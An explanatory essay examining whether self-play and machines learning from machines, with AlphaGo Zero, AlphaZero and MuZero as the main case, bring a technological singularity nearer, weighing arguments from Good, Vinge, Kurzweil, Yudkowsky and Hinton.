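# Whether Self-Improvement and Machines Learning from Machines Bring the Technological Singularity Nearer

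## What the claim says, and what its terms mean

The technological singularity is a hypothetical point after which machine-driven progress becomes too fast for people to follow or control. Some people think it will arrive sooner than most expect, because machines can now learn by playing against themselves, by learning from one another, and by helping to build their successors. The claim gained many of its followers in October 2017, when DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, announced AlphaGo Zero, a program that had surpassed all human players of the board game Go without studying any human games.

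In their announcement, *AlphaGo Zero*, Silver and Hassabis (2017) did not mention a singularity. They hoped that similar techniques might help with protein folding, energy use and the search for new materials. Within days, others linked the result to a singularity. In MIRI's *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate* (2017), the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky related it to his long-running dispute with Robin Hanson over whether AI capability will rise abruptly in one place or gradually across the economy. Yudkowsky counted the program as evidence for the abrupt view, while granting that Go is a closed system and that AlphaGo is not a general intelligence. He also distinguished fast gains from self-improvement, which popular versions of the claim tend to treat as the same thing. In about two years, Go programs had gone from posing no threat to professionals to playing far better than any human, but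 people had made the improvements to the design.

### How a program learns without examples

A neural network is a mathematical function made of many simple connected units. Its name comes from a loose resemblance to the brain's nerve cells, as Scientific American explained in its report on AlphaGo Zero. The weights are numbers that set how strongly each unit affects the next, and they store what the network has learned. Training adjusts the weights a little at a time to improve the network's outputs.

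Networks are often trained to copy human examples. In reinforcement learning, the program learns by trial and reward instead. It acts and receives a score, and the training procedure adjusts the weights to make high-scoring actions more likely. Computing power, the amount of arithmetic the hardware can do in a given time, limits how large a network a laboratory can train and how many trials the program gets.

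AlphaGo Zero combined these parts in a loop. Its network began by playing randomly against itself. Before each move, a tree search looked ahead through possible moves and replies, and usually found a better move than the network's first guess. Training then adjusted the weights so that the network would predict the moves the search had chosen and the eventual winner. The improved network made the search better, so the next round of games was stronger. People still supplied the rules, which determined who had won. *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge*, DeepMind's paper in *Nature*, states that the rules were the only knowledge of Go the program received.

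### Three versions of the singularity

The statistician I. J. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, gave the version on which most later argument rests. The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, filled in its steps:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any person, however clever.
2. Designing machines is one of those activities.
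3. So an ultraintelligent machine can design better machines than people can. If people designed it, it can design a machine better than itself.
4. The same reasoning holds for the new machine, and for the one after that.
5. If each machine does what it is capable of, machine intelligence climbs from generation to generation and leaves human intelligence far behind.

Good called the result an "intelligence explosion", a term that now covers any rapid escalation of AI capability caused by AI systems improving AI systems. He thought the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people would ever need to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it. He guessed that this machine would use vast artificial neural circuitry, but declined to guess how its successors would work, since machines would design them.

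The argument gives strong support for the claim that machines would keep improving, but weak support for any claim about how much or how soon. Steps 3 and 4 give a series of machines, each better than the last, but such a series can rise forever without passing a fixed limit. For example, if successive machines score 100, 110, 115 and 117.5 on some scale of intelligence, and each gain continues to be half the one before, every machine improves on its maker but none reaches 120. Chalmers points out that the argument also assumes intelligence can be measured and compared between systems.

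Chalmers restates the argument as three premises. AI will reach the human level; soon after, it will surpass the most intelligent human; and soon after that, it will be as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. He allows centuries for the first premise and decades for each of the others, provided that nothing, such as a nuclear war or a decision to prevent the research, stops capable systems from using their capacities. Someone could accept all three premises and still think the singularity is two hundred years away.

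Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, accepted Good's runaway in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993) but thought its main consequence was a limit on prediction. He described the singularity as the point where "our models must be discarded". Science-fiction writers who extrapolated technology carefully had once been able to set their wonders millions of years ahead. Vinge noticed that they now struggled to see past the near future, because they could not write plausibly about minds greater than their own. The mathematician John von Neumann had spoken in the 1950s of technological change approaching "some essential singularity", but Vinge thought he still had ordinary progress in mind. Vinge considered superhuman intelligence essential to the singularity, since without it he expected only an excess of technological wealth.

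In *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024), the inventor Ray Kurzweil describes the singularity as a merger of humans with machines. He expects nanotechnology to connect human brains to layers of artificial neurons in the cloud, multiplying a mind's computing power millions of times. He earlier defined the singularity more broadly, as a period of technological change so rapid and deep that it transforms human life irreversibly. In his account, the main driver is the falling price of computation, which he attributes to a feedback loop in which each advance in information technology makes the next one easier to design.

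Vinge's singularity leaves people behind, whereas Kurzweil expects people to enhance their own minds quickly enough to adapt. A program like AlphaGo Zero matters most to Good's version, in which machines must improve without people teaching them, and to Vinge's, to the extent that the loss of foresight he predicts follows from Good's runaway self-improvement. Kurzweil's merger depends at least as much on brain interfaces and nanotechnology, and a Go program is not evidence about either.

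### Infinity in an equation

A mathematical singularity is a point in a growth model at which some quantity becomes infinite in finite time. Ordinary exponential growth never gets there. A process that speeds up fast enough does, and Chalmers quotes a simple case from an essay Yudkowsky wrote in 1996. Suppose that computing speed doubles with every two years of designers' work, and that AI systems as able as people take over the designing. The first doubling takes two years. The designers now run twice as fast, so the second takes one year, the third six months and the fourth three. The whole infinite series adds up to four years:

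2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4

Chalmers calls this a speed explosion and distinguishes it from an intelligence explosion, since machines can become faster without becoming more intelligent, and vice versa. He also notes that the series cannot reach infinity under the laws of physics. Speed and intelligence could still rise a long way before they reach a physical limit.

Such an infinity is a property of the equation, and marks a date by which the equation must stop describing the world. A population forecast from 1960 is an example. The physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a model to nearly two thousand years of population estimates and found that the number of people would become infinite around late 2026. As a joke, they chose Friday 13 November, von Foerster's birthday, as the exact day, with a stated error of five and a half years either way. *Scientists predicted doomsday for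 November 13, 2026* (Gibbs, 2026) reports that when the day came, world population was a little above 8 billion and many governments were worried about low birth rates. The model's projections had been fairly accurate until about 1993. It failed because people chose to have fewer children, a possibility it did not include.

None of the three versions of the technological singularity requires a point at which growth becomes infinite. Kurzweil says explicitly that he uses the word as a metaphor and does not expect rates of change to become infinite. A growth model that reaches infinity in some year therefore does not forecast a technological singularity in that year. Nor would Good's claim be refuted by a proof that nothing can grow forever.

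### Four things that "machines learning from machines" can mean

In self-play, a program trains on games against itself. As the program gets stronger, so does its opponent, which gives it better games to learn from. This feedback made AlphaGo Zero better only at Go. DeepMind's engineers wrote the procedure that turned finished games into new weights, and getting better at Go did not enable the program to write a better procedure.

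A laboratory can also train a model on another model's output. Researchers call this distillation when the aim is to reproduce that output. A small, cheap model may learn to give a large model's answers, or a network may learn to produce at once what a slower process reached by long calculation. AlphaGo Zero's network learned in this second way, by predicting the moves that its tree search had picked, so a program can use both self-play and distillation.

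Copies of one model start with identical weights, so they can pool what each has learned, whereas people cannot merge their memories. Engineers can run a thousand copies on a thousand different tasks, work out how each copy's experience should change the weights, and apply the combined change to every copy, so that each learns faster and more broadly than it would alone.

Self-play, distillation and pooling, as described so far, change how well a system does a given task but not the method of improvement, which its designers set. In recursive self-improvement, AI systems do some of the research that produces the next AI system. They may write the training code, propose a new network design, or choose which experiments should get scarce computing power. If the new system is better at this research than its predecessor, the ability to improve AI has itself improved, and the new system can help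 build a better one in turn.

Sources disagree about how much human help "self-improvement" allows, and whether it exists yet depends largely on the answer. *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near* (Sanders, 2026) describes it as improvement without human input. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) uses a scale from the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy that is based on what improves. At the lowest level, a program alters its own code without necessarily getting better, as some computer viruses do. Weak self-improvement raises performance within a fixed framework, with diminishing returns, while strong self-improvement raises the program's capacity to improve.

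Zhang and colleagues judge that no deployed system has convincingly reached the strong level, but they consider only single systems that work on themselves. A whole laboratory, counting its researchers and models together, would pass the test more easily, because its capacity to improve its models rises as soon as those models make its research more productive. That effect could bring a singularity sooner whether or not people remain involved, so the broader sense of self-improvement, which allows any share of human help, is more useful for a question about timing.

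The distinction between skill at a task and the ability to improve is also blurry, because some skills help build better programs. Skill at Go doesn't help anyone build a better Go program. But when a laboratory uses trial and reward to make a model better at writing software, it trains the model on a fixed task and also makes it more useful for the laboratory's next project.

### The claim as a chain

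With the terms in place, the argument from self-taught machines to an early singularity has five links:

1. Learning without human data works.
2. It works beyond games.
3. The gains feed back into AI research.
4. The feedback outruns the rising difficulty of further progress.
5. All this happens before the date people expected.

AlphaGo Zero showed that learning without human data works for one game, Go. Extending the method beyond games requires a checker, meaning whatever determines whether an attempt succeeded. In Go, the rules do this instantly. A proof checker can do it for mathematics and a test suite for software, though a program may pass its tests and still be wrong. Legal strategies and theories of history take longer to judge, and people may never agree on the verdict. For the new skills to speed up AI research, they must be ones that laboratories lack. Researchers also tend to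 find the easy improvements early, so the help AI gives must grow faster than the problems get harder for the loop to produce runaway improvement rather than ordinary progress.

A chain of claims like this is less likely to hold than any one of its links. Someone who grants that learning without human data works, and who gives each of the other four links an 80 per cent chance if the earlier ones hold, should give the whole chain about a 41 per cent chance. If a link fails, though, only this argument fails. Vinge listed four routes to superhuman intelligence, including computer networks, closer ties between people and computers, and biological enhancement of the human mind. Even on the AI route, a model that learned mostly from human writing could help build its successor, and recursive self-improvement could proceed with little or no self-play.

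"Sooner than expected" also has no meaning until someone states the expected date and the event it refers to. ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026) dates his claim to July 2026. In December, Sanders reported that Altman had placed humanity "on the eve of the singularity", and noted that the term has no agreed measurable threshold. Firmer definitions help only partly, because forecasters expected such different dates. Good thought it more likely than not that an ultraintelligent machine would appear in the twentieth century. Chalmers wrote in 2010 that human-level AI within three decades would surprise him. An ultraintelligent machine in 2030 would therefore arrive about thirty years later than Good expected but at least ten years earlier than Chalmers did.

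## How the AlphaGo programs learned, from human games to self-play

The evidence that a machine can learn without human data comes from a series of programs that DeepMind built between 2015 and 2019. The first, AlphaGo, began by studying 160,000 games between strong amateurs. Over the next four years, DeepMind's researchers removed the human games, then most of what they had designed specifically for Go, and finally the rules that the program had used to look ahead. Each time, the new program played at least as well as the version they tested it against.

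### Why Go was hard for computers

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid of 19 by 19 points, capturing any stones they surround. The player who controls more of the board at the end wins. The game has no hidden information and no element of chance, so in principle a computer could follow every line of play to its end. The number of lines is about b to the power d, where b is the number of legal moves in a typical position and d is the number of moves in a typical game. In *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016) estimated that b is about 35 and d about 80 in chess, while b is about 250 and d about 150 in Go. By these estimates, the number of lines has 124 digits for chess and 360 for Go.

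No computer can search chess or Go exhaustively, yet a chess program beat the human world champion in 1997. Chess programs look a limited number of moves ahead, then score the resulting position with a formula that strong players helped design. The formula counts the pieces and weighs factors such as pawn structure and king safety. Nobody found a comparable formula for Go. According to the textbook *Learning to Play* (2026), the game was too subtle for scientists to write down rules of thumb that worked, so programs had to learn that knowledge instead.

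The best Go programs before AlphaGo judged a position using rollouts, which meant playing many fast, partly random games from it to the end and counting how often each side won. They combined this with Monte Carlo tree search, which plays more of the simulated games from moves that have done well so far. These programs reached strong amateur level. To improve further, a program needed a better way to pick the few moves worth considering and a way to judge a position without playing it out.

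### AlphaGo and Master: human games first

AlphaGo used a neural network called the policy network to give every legal move a probability, and another called the value network to estimate which side would win.

Silver and colleagues first trained the policy network to predict human players' moves, using about 30 million positions from KGS, an online Go server. After three weeks of training on 50 graphics processors, it predicted the human player's move 57 per cent of the time in positions it had not seen, against 44 per cent for the best earlier system. They then improved a copy of this network by self-play. The copy played against randomly chosen earlier versions of itself, and training made moves from won games more likely and moves from lost games less likely. After a day, it was beating the original network in more than 80 per cent of games.

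Another reason for self-play was that the value network, when trained on the human games, memorised their results instead of learning to judge positions. This happened because successive positions in a game differ by one stone and share the same result. The researchers therefore had the improved policy network play 30 million new games against itself and took a single position from each, which gave them more independent examples than any archive of human games could have supplied.

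During a match, tree search used both networks and averaged the value network's estimate of each new position with the result of one rollout. The search worked better with the original policy network, which copied people, than with the stronger one trained by self-play. The researchers attributed this to people considering a varied set of promising moves, while self-play had taught the network to concentrate on a single best one. AlphaGo therefore relied on human play for its candidate moves and mainly on self-play for judging positions. It also used features that people had designed, such as the number of empty points next to each group of stones and a test of whether a "ladder", a capturing sequence that can run across the board, would succeed.

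In October 2015 AlphaGo beat the European champion, Fan Hui, by five games to nil, the first time a program had beaten a professional on the full board without a handicap. Fan Hui won two of five informal games played at a faster pace. The version he faced ran on 1,202 ordinary processors and 176 graphics processors.

A later version, AlphaGo Lee, beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, by four games to one in March 2016. The main change was in how its value network learned. *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* explains that the training games came from the whole program, including its tree search, instead of from the policy network alone, and that DeepMind's researchers repeated the cycle several times. The paper describes this as a first step towards AlphaGo Zero.

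Master followed in January 2017 and won all 60 of its online games against top professionals. Silver and Hassabis say it also beat Ke Jie, then the world number one. Master already had AlphaGo Zero's network design, tree search and learning algorithm, but it still relied on human help. It began by copying human games, used the hand-designed features, and played rollouts.

### AlphaGo Zero's algorithm

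AlphaGo Zero did without all three. It replaced the two networks with one, written

(p, v) = f(s)

where s is the position, described by the stones on the board now and over the previous seven moves, and by whose turn it is. The output p is a list of 362 probabilities, one for each point on the board and one for passing. The output v is a number between −1 and +1 that estimates the result for the player about to move, with −1 for a certain loss and +1 for a certain win. At the start the weights are random, so both outputs are worthless.

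Before each move, the program builds a tree of possible continuations by running 1,600 simulations, which takes about 0.4 seconds. For each move a in the tree, it keeps the network's probability P(a), the number of visits so far N(a), and the average value Q(a) of the positions that those visits reached. One simulation has three steps:

1. Starting from the current position, follow the move with the highest Q(a) + U(a), and repeat from the position it leads to, until the path arrives at a position that is new to the tree.
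2. Run the network once on the new position. Its p supplies the probabilities for the moves available there, and its v estimates who is winning.
3. Go back along the path, adding one visit to each move on it and including v in each move's average, with the sign switched for the opponent's moves.

The term U(a) is a bonus for moves that the network likes and the search has not yet examined much:

U(a) = k × P(a) × √(total visits to all moves here) ÷ (1 + N(a))

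The constant k sets how much the search explores. Early on, the bonus dominates and the search follows the network's suggestions. A move's bonus shrinks as the search visits it more, so the choice depends increasingly on how well each move has turned out. If a simulation reaches the end of a game, the program scores the game by the rules instead of using the network's estimate.

After the search, the program rates each move by its share of the visits, written π(a). For the first 30 moves of a training game, it picks moves at random in proportion to these shares, so that games differ. After that, it plays the most visited move. It also mixes random noise into the network's probabilities at the current position, so that any move might be tried.

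A finished game yields one training example for each position: the position s, the visit shares π, and the result z, which is +1 if the player to move went on to win and −1 if that player lost. Training adjusts the weights θ to reduce a single number, the loss:

loss = (z − v)² − Σ π(a) log p(a) + c‖θ‖²

The first term is small when the network predicted the result correctly. The second is smallest when the network's move probabilities equal the visit shares. The third penalises large weights, which makes the network less likely to memorise individual games.

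The program then repeats the cycle with the new weights. In AlphaGo Zero, the best network so far generated the games, 25,000 at a time, while training continued on the latest 500,000 games. After every 1,000 training steps, the new network played 400 games against the best one and had to win more than 55 per cent to replace it.

### One position, worked through

Suppose Black is to move and the network gives non-negligible probability to only three moves, A, B and C. The numbers below are invented, and k is 1.

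| Move | Network's probability P | Visits after 100 simulations | Average value Q | Bonus U | Q + U | Visits after 1,600 simulations | Visit share π |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 60 | 0.10 | 0.098 | 0.198 | 240 | 0.150 |
| B | 0.30 | 30 | 0.19 | 0.097 | 0.287 | 1,320 | 0.825 |
| C | 0.10 | 10 | 0.10 | 0.091 | 0.191 | 40 | 0.025 |

After 100 simulations the visits still match the network's first guess, which favoured A. For move A, the bonus is 0.60 × √100 ÷ 61, or 0.098. The three bonuses are almost equal, so the average values decide the next simulation, which goes to B. If the averages stay the same, B keeps getting most of the simulations, but its bonus gradually falls, so the search still tries A and C occasionally. By the end B has 1,320 of the 1,600 visits.

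Black plays B and eventually wins, so z is +1. If the network's value for this position was 0.1, the first term of the loss is (1 − 0.1)², or 0.81. The second term is 1.13, and would fall to 0.54 if the network's probabilities equaled the visit shares. Training averages the loss over 2,048 positions and adjusts the weights slightly, after which the network gives B a probability somewhat above 0.30 in similar positions.

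If Black had lost, the target for B would still have been 0.825, because the result of the game trains only the value output. A single result is an unreliable guide to the value of a position, since a player can lose from a good position through a later mistake. Over millions of games, the value output approaches the average result from similar positions.

### Why the loop makes the program stronger

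The network can learn from its own program's play without just repeating its errors because the search plays better than the network does alone. Suppose the network rates highly a capture that loses to a reply two moves later. The search will usually reach the position after the reply, where the damage is easier to see, and will shift its visits to other moves. Training then teaches the network to avoid the capture without a search. The next search starts from a better first guess and can use its 1,600 simulations on subtler problems.

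Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, described this pattern in general terms the day after DeepMind's announcement. His *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification* (2017) divides it into two operations. Amplification calls a weak but fast decision-maker many times to produce a better decision than a single call would. In AlphaGo Zero, tree search does this with the network. The second operation, which others call distillation, trains the network to match the search. The search improves along with the network, so the training target keeps changing.

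Christiano was interested in safety. Reinforcement learning normally needs a score to maximise, and he thought it was hard to write one that captures what people care about. He hoped that another kind of amplification, such as letting a system think for longer or break a question into parts, could make it more capable without changing its aims. He did not think tree search in pursuit of a simple goal in the real world would do that.

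By his description, the improvement would stop at a fixed point, where the search no longer changes the network's choices and further training has no effect. The process can reach that point only if the network is large enough to store what the search discovers. The quality of the result also depends on the game. A commenter on Christiano's post pointed out that even a game of Go between bad players eventually has a winner, which gives the network real results to learn from. Without such results to train the value output, the search and the network could come to agree on a wrong evaluation.

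Self-play does not guarantee steady progress. Earlier research had suggested that a network trained this way would cycle without improving or forget what it had learned, but DeepMind's researchers saw neither problem in AlphaGo Zero, whose playing strength rose smoothly through training.

### What self-play achieved in Go

DeepMind trained AlphaGo Zero twice. The shorter run took three days and produced 4.9 million games. The program became stronger than AlphaGo Lee after 36 hours and, at the end of the run, beat it 100 games to 0 under the conditions of the Lee Sedol match. The longer run used a network with twice as many layers, took 40 days and produced 29 million games. The resulting program beat Master 89 games to 11.

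AlphaGo Zero played its matches on one machine with four of Google's tensor processing units, chips designed for neural networks, while AlphaGo Lee had used 48. Training took far more hardware. If a game lasts 200 moves and each move takes 0.4 seconds, 4.9 million games would take about twelve years to play one after another, so finishing them in three days means playing about 1,500 at once. Updating the network's weights took another 64 graphics processors.

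Three hours into the three-day run, the program captured stones greedily, like a human beginner. By 19 hours it had learned the basics of territory and of which groups could survive, and by 70 hours it was playing balanced games with several battles at once. It rediscovered standard corner sequences that professionals use, then came to favor previously unknown variations. It learned about ladders surprisingly late. Human beginners learn them early, and DeepMind's researchers had built a test for them into the first AlphaGo.

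DeepMind also compared self-play with learning from human games by training an identical network to copy games from the KGS server. That network was stronger at first and remained better at predicting professionals' moves, but the self-taught program overtook it in playing strength within 24 hours of training and ended up much stronger.

DeepMind rated the programs on the Elo scale, on which a 400-point gap means the stronger player is favored by ten to one. Each program had five seconds per move. One player was AlphaGo Zero's network without search, which chose the move with the highest probability.

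| Player | Began with human games | Elo rating |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero, 40-day version | No | 5,185 |
| Master | Yes | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Lee | Yes | 3,739 |
| The version that beat Fan Hui | Yes | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Zero's network without search | No | 3,055 |

Search therefore added 2,130 points. That gap implies odds of about 211,000 to 1 (10 to the power 2,130/400) that the full program would beat its own network. The figure is an extrapolation, because nobody plays enough games to observe such odds. Smaller gaps can be checked against match results. The 327 points between AlphaGo Zero and Master imply odds of 6.6 to 1, and in their match, played at a slower pace, AlphaGo Zero won about eight games for each one it lost. Ratings based on programs playing one another can also be too high, so the researchers included the matches against Fan Hui and Lee Sedol to tie the scale to human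 players. On that scale, AlphaGo Zero was more than 1,500 points above the best human players, according to the blog post *truth from zero* (2017).

Without looking ahead, the network was rated within 89 points of the program that had beaten Fan Hui with a large tree search. Distillation had condensed a great deal of searching into a single calculation. But after 40 days of training to match the search, the network alone was still rated far below it.

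### AlphaZero and MuZero

AlphaGo Zero still had some help specific to Go. Its designers gave it the rules, a scoring method, and a network that matched the grid of the board. They also turned every training position into eight by rotating and reflecting it, since the resulting positions are equivalent in Go.

AlphaZero dropped the rotations and reflections, which do not work in chess because pawns move only forwards. It predicted the expected result instead of the chance of winning, because chess games can be drawn. It also kept one continually updated network, without the 55 per cent test. The researchers used almost the same settings to train separate copies for Go, chess and shogi, a Japanese relative of chess in which captured pieces can return to the board. People still supplied the rules and chose how to represent each game's board and moves.

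Silver, Hubert and colleagues published the full results in December 2018 in *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go*. AlphaZero overtook Stockfish, a leading chess program, after four hours of training and Elmo, a champion shogi program, after two. In 1,000 chess games against Stockfish, AlphaZero won 155, lost 6 and drew the rest, while examining about a thousandth as many positions per second. It won 91 per cent of its shogi games against Elmo and 61 per cent of its Go games against the three-day version of AlphaGo Zero.

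These short times depended on 5,000 tensor processing units generating games in parallel, and Go took much longer than the other games. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) had reported that AlphaZero passed AlphaGo Lee after eight hours. In the 2018 paper this took 30 hours, and the whole Go run lasted 13 days.

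AlphaZero's search still relied on the rules to tell it what position each imagined move would produce. MuZero learned to do this part for itself. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, gave it three connected functions, which they trained together:

- One turns the actual position into a list of numbers, the hidden state.
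- Another takes a hidden state and a possible move, and produces the next hidden state and any immediate reward.
- The last takes a hidden state and produces move probabilities and a value, as AlphaZero's network does.

The search can then look ahead entirely within hidden states. Training requires only that these states lead to accurate predictions of moves, values and rewards, so they need not correspond to positions on a board. MuZero slightly exceeded AlphaZero's strength in Go and matched its superhuman play in chess and shogi. Because MuZero did not need a simulator of the rules to look ahead, the researchers could also apply it to 57 Atari video games, where its median score was about twenty times that of human testers.

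MuZero planned with a learned model instead of the rules, although DeepMind describes it more broadly as working without knowledge of the rules. During training it played real games, in which the actual rules determined what each move did, when the game ended and who had won. It also received a list of the legal moves in the current position, though not in the positions it simulated while planning. In Go, it gained from searching for up to a hundred times as long as it had in training. On Atari games the gains levelled off at about 100 simulations, perhaps because its model of those games was less accurate.

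### What improved itself, and what people improved

AlphaGo Zero improved its own weights, and nobody chose examples or corrected mistakes during training. On Yampolskiy's scale this is only weak self-improvement. People supplied the rules, the goal of winning, the network design, the search algorithm and the loss function, and the program improved none of these.

Those human choices had a large effect on the outcome. To measure it, DeepMind's researchers trained four network designs on the same set of self-play games. Using a newer type of network, borrowed from image recognition, raised playing strength by over 600 Elo points, and combining the policy and value networks into one added about 600 more. Either change alone would make the improved program about a 30 to 1 favorite against the version without it.

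The ratings of the successive programs suggest the same thing. The rating rose by 1,119 points from AlphaGo Lee to Master, which still began by learning from human games. It rose by another 327 from Master to AlphaGo Zero, which dropped the human games, the hand-designed features and the rollouts. The programs differed in too many ways to credit each change with an exact number of points. But most of the rise after the Lee Sedol match came before DeepMind stopped using human games, so learning without them cannot have been the main cause.

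One part of the project came closer to a program improving its own method. The researchers used an automatic optimiser to choose some of the search settings, testing which values made a network from a preliminary run play best. Before the 40-day run they tuned the settings again with the network from the three-day run, so the results of one training run helped to configure the next. But people had decided which settings to tune and how, and the optimiser was a separate, general-purpose tool that did not improve as the network got better at Go.

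## The case that self-taught machines bring the singularity nearer

AlphaGo Zero improved only its own weights, and only at Go, so concluding that the singularity will come early requires further argument. Within weeks, *Towards 'singularity'*, an October 2017 editorial in Business Standard, offered the shortest version of that argument. It described the ability to teach oneself a skill as a key component of intelligence, noted that AI seemed to be developing it, and concluded that the singularity had "certainly edged closer". But a machine could teach itself one skill after another without ever helping to build a better machine, and "closer" does not specify by how much.

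Eliezer Yudkowsky, the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel have each made a more careful case. Yudkowsky bases his on the Go programs, Hinton on the ease of copying software, and Patel on recent results in mathematics.

### Yudkowsky: the Go programs did not need what people knew

In his 2017 post for MIRI, Yudkowsky used AlphaGo Zero to test two accounts of where AI capability comes from. As he understood Robin Hanson, it comes mainly from accumulated knowledge of particular subjects and from specialised components, which many companies develop and supply to one another. On this view, a system's overall design, which they called its architecture, matters much less, and a single laboratory cannot get far ahead because it needs what the others produce.

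Yudkowsky thought that architecture mattered a great deal. His example was the gap between people and chimpanzees, which he attributed to a better brain design. Hanson had answered that the gap looked like a one-time gain that came when people became able to accumulate culture.

The argument from Go runs as follows:

1. If Hanson's account were right, a program with no human knowledge of Go and no specialised parts should have been weak or slow to improve.
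2. AlphaGo Zero had neither, yet it beat its predecessors. The tactics that players had developed over centuries had turned out to be unnecessary.
3. Go programs became superhuman within about two years, although no program redesigned itself.
4. So accumulated human knowledge and a market in components do not reliably hold AI back, and gains can be abrupt even before machines improve their own design.

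The third premise matters most for timing. In the earlier debate, Yudkowsky had based most of his case for an abrupt rise on self-improvement. Now he had an example of what looked like a similar rise without self-improvement. The pace had surprised him too, and he wrote that he had lost money betting against it.

Yudkowsky granted that AlphaGo lacks whatever makes people general thinkers, but thought this strengthened his case. Hanson expected even systems with this generality to progress slowly and depend on outside components. Yudkowsky reasoned that if Hanson were right, a program without this generality should have done no better, yet AlphaGo had improved very fast with hardly any outside help.

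Critics could reply that Go is a closed system. The rules contain everything there is to know about the game, so a program can learn it all by playing, whereas nobody can work out how a drug affects the liver without observing livers. Yudkowsky accepted the description. But people had the complete rules of Go as well, he pointed out, and after centuries of play they had not reached the level that the program passed in three days. Anyone who still expected slow progress would therefore have to believe three things together:

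- The world outside games contains facts that are very hard to learn, even for a machine that can get through centuries of human learning in days.
- People have nevertheless gathered those facts, although they are such slow learners.
- Machines cannot quickly absorb the facts that people have gathered, although people absorb them from one another.

He called this a "world-wrecking assumption" because he thought relying on it would end the world if it was false, and he urged readers to watch for evidence against it.

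The comparison between centuries and three days is less lopsided than it sounds, because the program played many games at once. A commenter on the LessWrong forum's copy of the MIRI post compared the number of games instead. He guessed that a serious player plays about 44,000 in a lifetime and that humanity has played about five trillion. AlphaGo Zero needed about five million, a millionth of his total for humanity but more than a hundred times his figure for one serious player. Other commenters replied that the number of games means little for people, who also improve by solving set problems and discussing games with stronger players.

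These rough estimates suggest that the program needed far less play than a civilisation starting from nothing, but far more than a person with a teacher. The second comparison somewhat understates the program's achievement, because no teacher has brought anyone to AlphaGo Zero's level. Still, learning from few examples is the advantage that Hanson attributes to culture, and it would matter more outside games, where a single trial can take days or cost a great deal.

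DeepMind's ratings support Yudkowsky's point about architecture more than his point about human knowledge, because most of the later gains came with Master, which still relied on human games. Part of the new design came from image recognition, which looks a little like Hanson's idea of a trade in components. Yudkowsky answered that the idea was already public, so rivals who could not build AlphaGo Zero lacked only Google's chips or DeepMind's skill in using such ideas. Hanson published a reply questioning how much one game could show about general AI.

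Later events supported only part of the argument. Rereading the post about three years on, Daniel Kokotajlo, who has since become a prominent AI forecaster, thought that much of it also applied to OpenAI's language models GPT-2 and GPT-3. They had a simple, standard design and a lot of computing power, beat many specialised programs, and improved substantially just by getting bigger. A year later he judged that GPT-3 had been a year or two ahead of everyone else. This supports the claims that simple designs can succeed and that one laboratory can take a lead. But the GPT models learned from an enormous amount of human writing, so they are not an example of machines doing without human knowledge. One commenter had expected this in 2017, writing that most of what any person knows comes from other people and that a general AI would be in the same position.

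### Hinton: what one copy learns, every copy can learn

Hinton's argument applies even to a machine that learns only from human writing, without self-play. He left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the dangers of AI and won a Nobel Prize in 2024 for his work on neural networks.

Hinton set out the argument in the abstract of an autumn 2023 talk, *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?* (Hinton, 2023). Digital computers use a lot of energy and need precise manufacturing, but exactly the same model can run on any number of them, and its knowledge survives when one breaks. Hinton calls such a model immortal. A brain's knowledge depends on the peculiarities of its own cells and dies with them. The same would be true of a low-power computer built to work like a brain. Such a computer could pass on its knowledge only if another learned to mimic its outputs, which he calls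 "a slow and painful process".

Identical digital copies can pool what they learn by averaging their weight changes. Hinton thinks this is why chatbots such as GPT-4 can learn thousands of times more than any one person. Digital systems can also use backpropagation, the standard method for working out how each weight should change, which he says handles large networks much better than any learning method yet found for brain-like hardware. He concludes that digital computation is probably far better than biology at acquiring knowledge and may soon produce something much more intelligent than people.

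Hinton compares how much information people share by talking with how much copies of a model share by averaging their weights. A sentence contains about 100 bits, according to TeamDay's *Geoffrey Hinton*, a summary of one of his talks. In CEOInterviews' *Geoffrey Hinton on digital AI advantage*, he says that copies with a trillion connections exchange something like a trillion bits when they average their weights. By these figures, one round of averaging carries the same amount of information as ten billion sentences, which would take a person about 1,600 years to say at one sentence every five seconds without stopping.

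Hinton has also argued that chatbots probably have a better way than the human brain of getting knowledge into their connections. In an exchange with the interviewer Scott Pelley that Digital Scholarship quotes, he said that the biggest chatbots had only about a trillion connections, compared with about 100 trillion in the brain, yet knew far more than Pelley did.

This reasoning changed Hinton's expectations. He had always believed that AI would become smarter by working more like a brain. Then, he says in CEOInterviews' *Geoffrey Hinton on AI architecture*, he "suddenly realized" that digital systems already had something much better. If the best way to reach superhuman AI had been to understand the brain more deeply, getting there could have taken a very long time. On his new view, the methods that laboratories were already using might be enough.

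But the bandwidth comparison overstates the advantage. All trillion weights may change even if the copies have learned only one new fact between them, so the number of bits exchanged is only an upper limit on the knowledge exchanged. A sentence can also be much more useful than its 100 bits suggest, because the listener already knows the language and usually something about the subject. Telling a chemist which catalyst worked may save her a year of work. Copies do share knowledge faster than people, but probably not ten billion times faster.

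It is also unclear how much the argument should change anyone's expected date. Laboratories already train large models by splitting the data among many processors and combining the resulting changes, so forecasts extrapolated from recent progress already include the benefit of sharing. The argument gives people a reason to expect superhuman AI sooner only if they had overlooked this advantage, as Hinton says he had, or if laboratories extend the sharing to something new. For example, millions of copies working in offices and laboratories might learn from each day's experience and pool it overnight.

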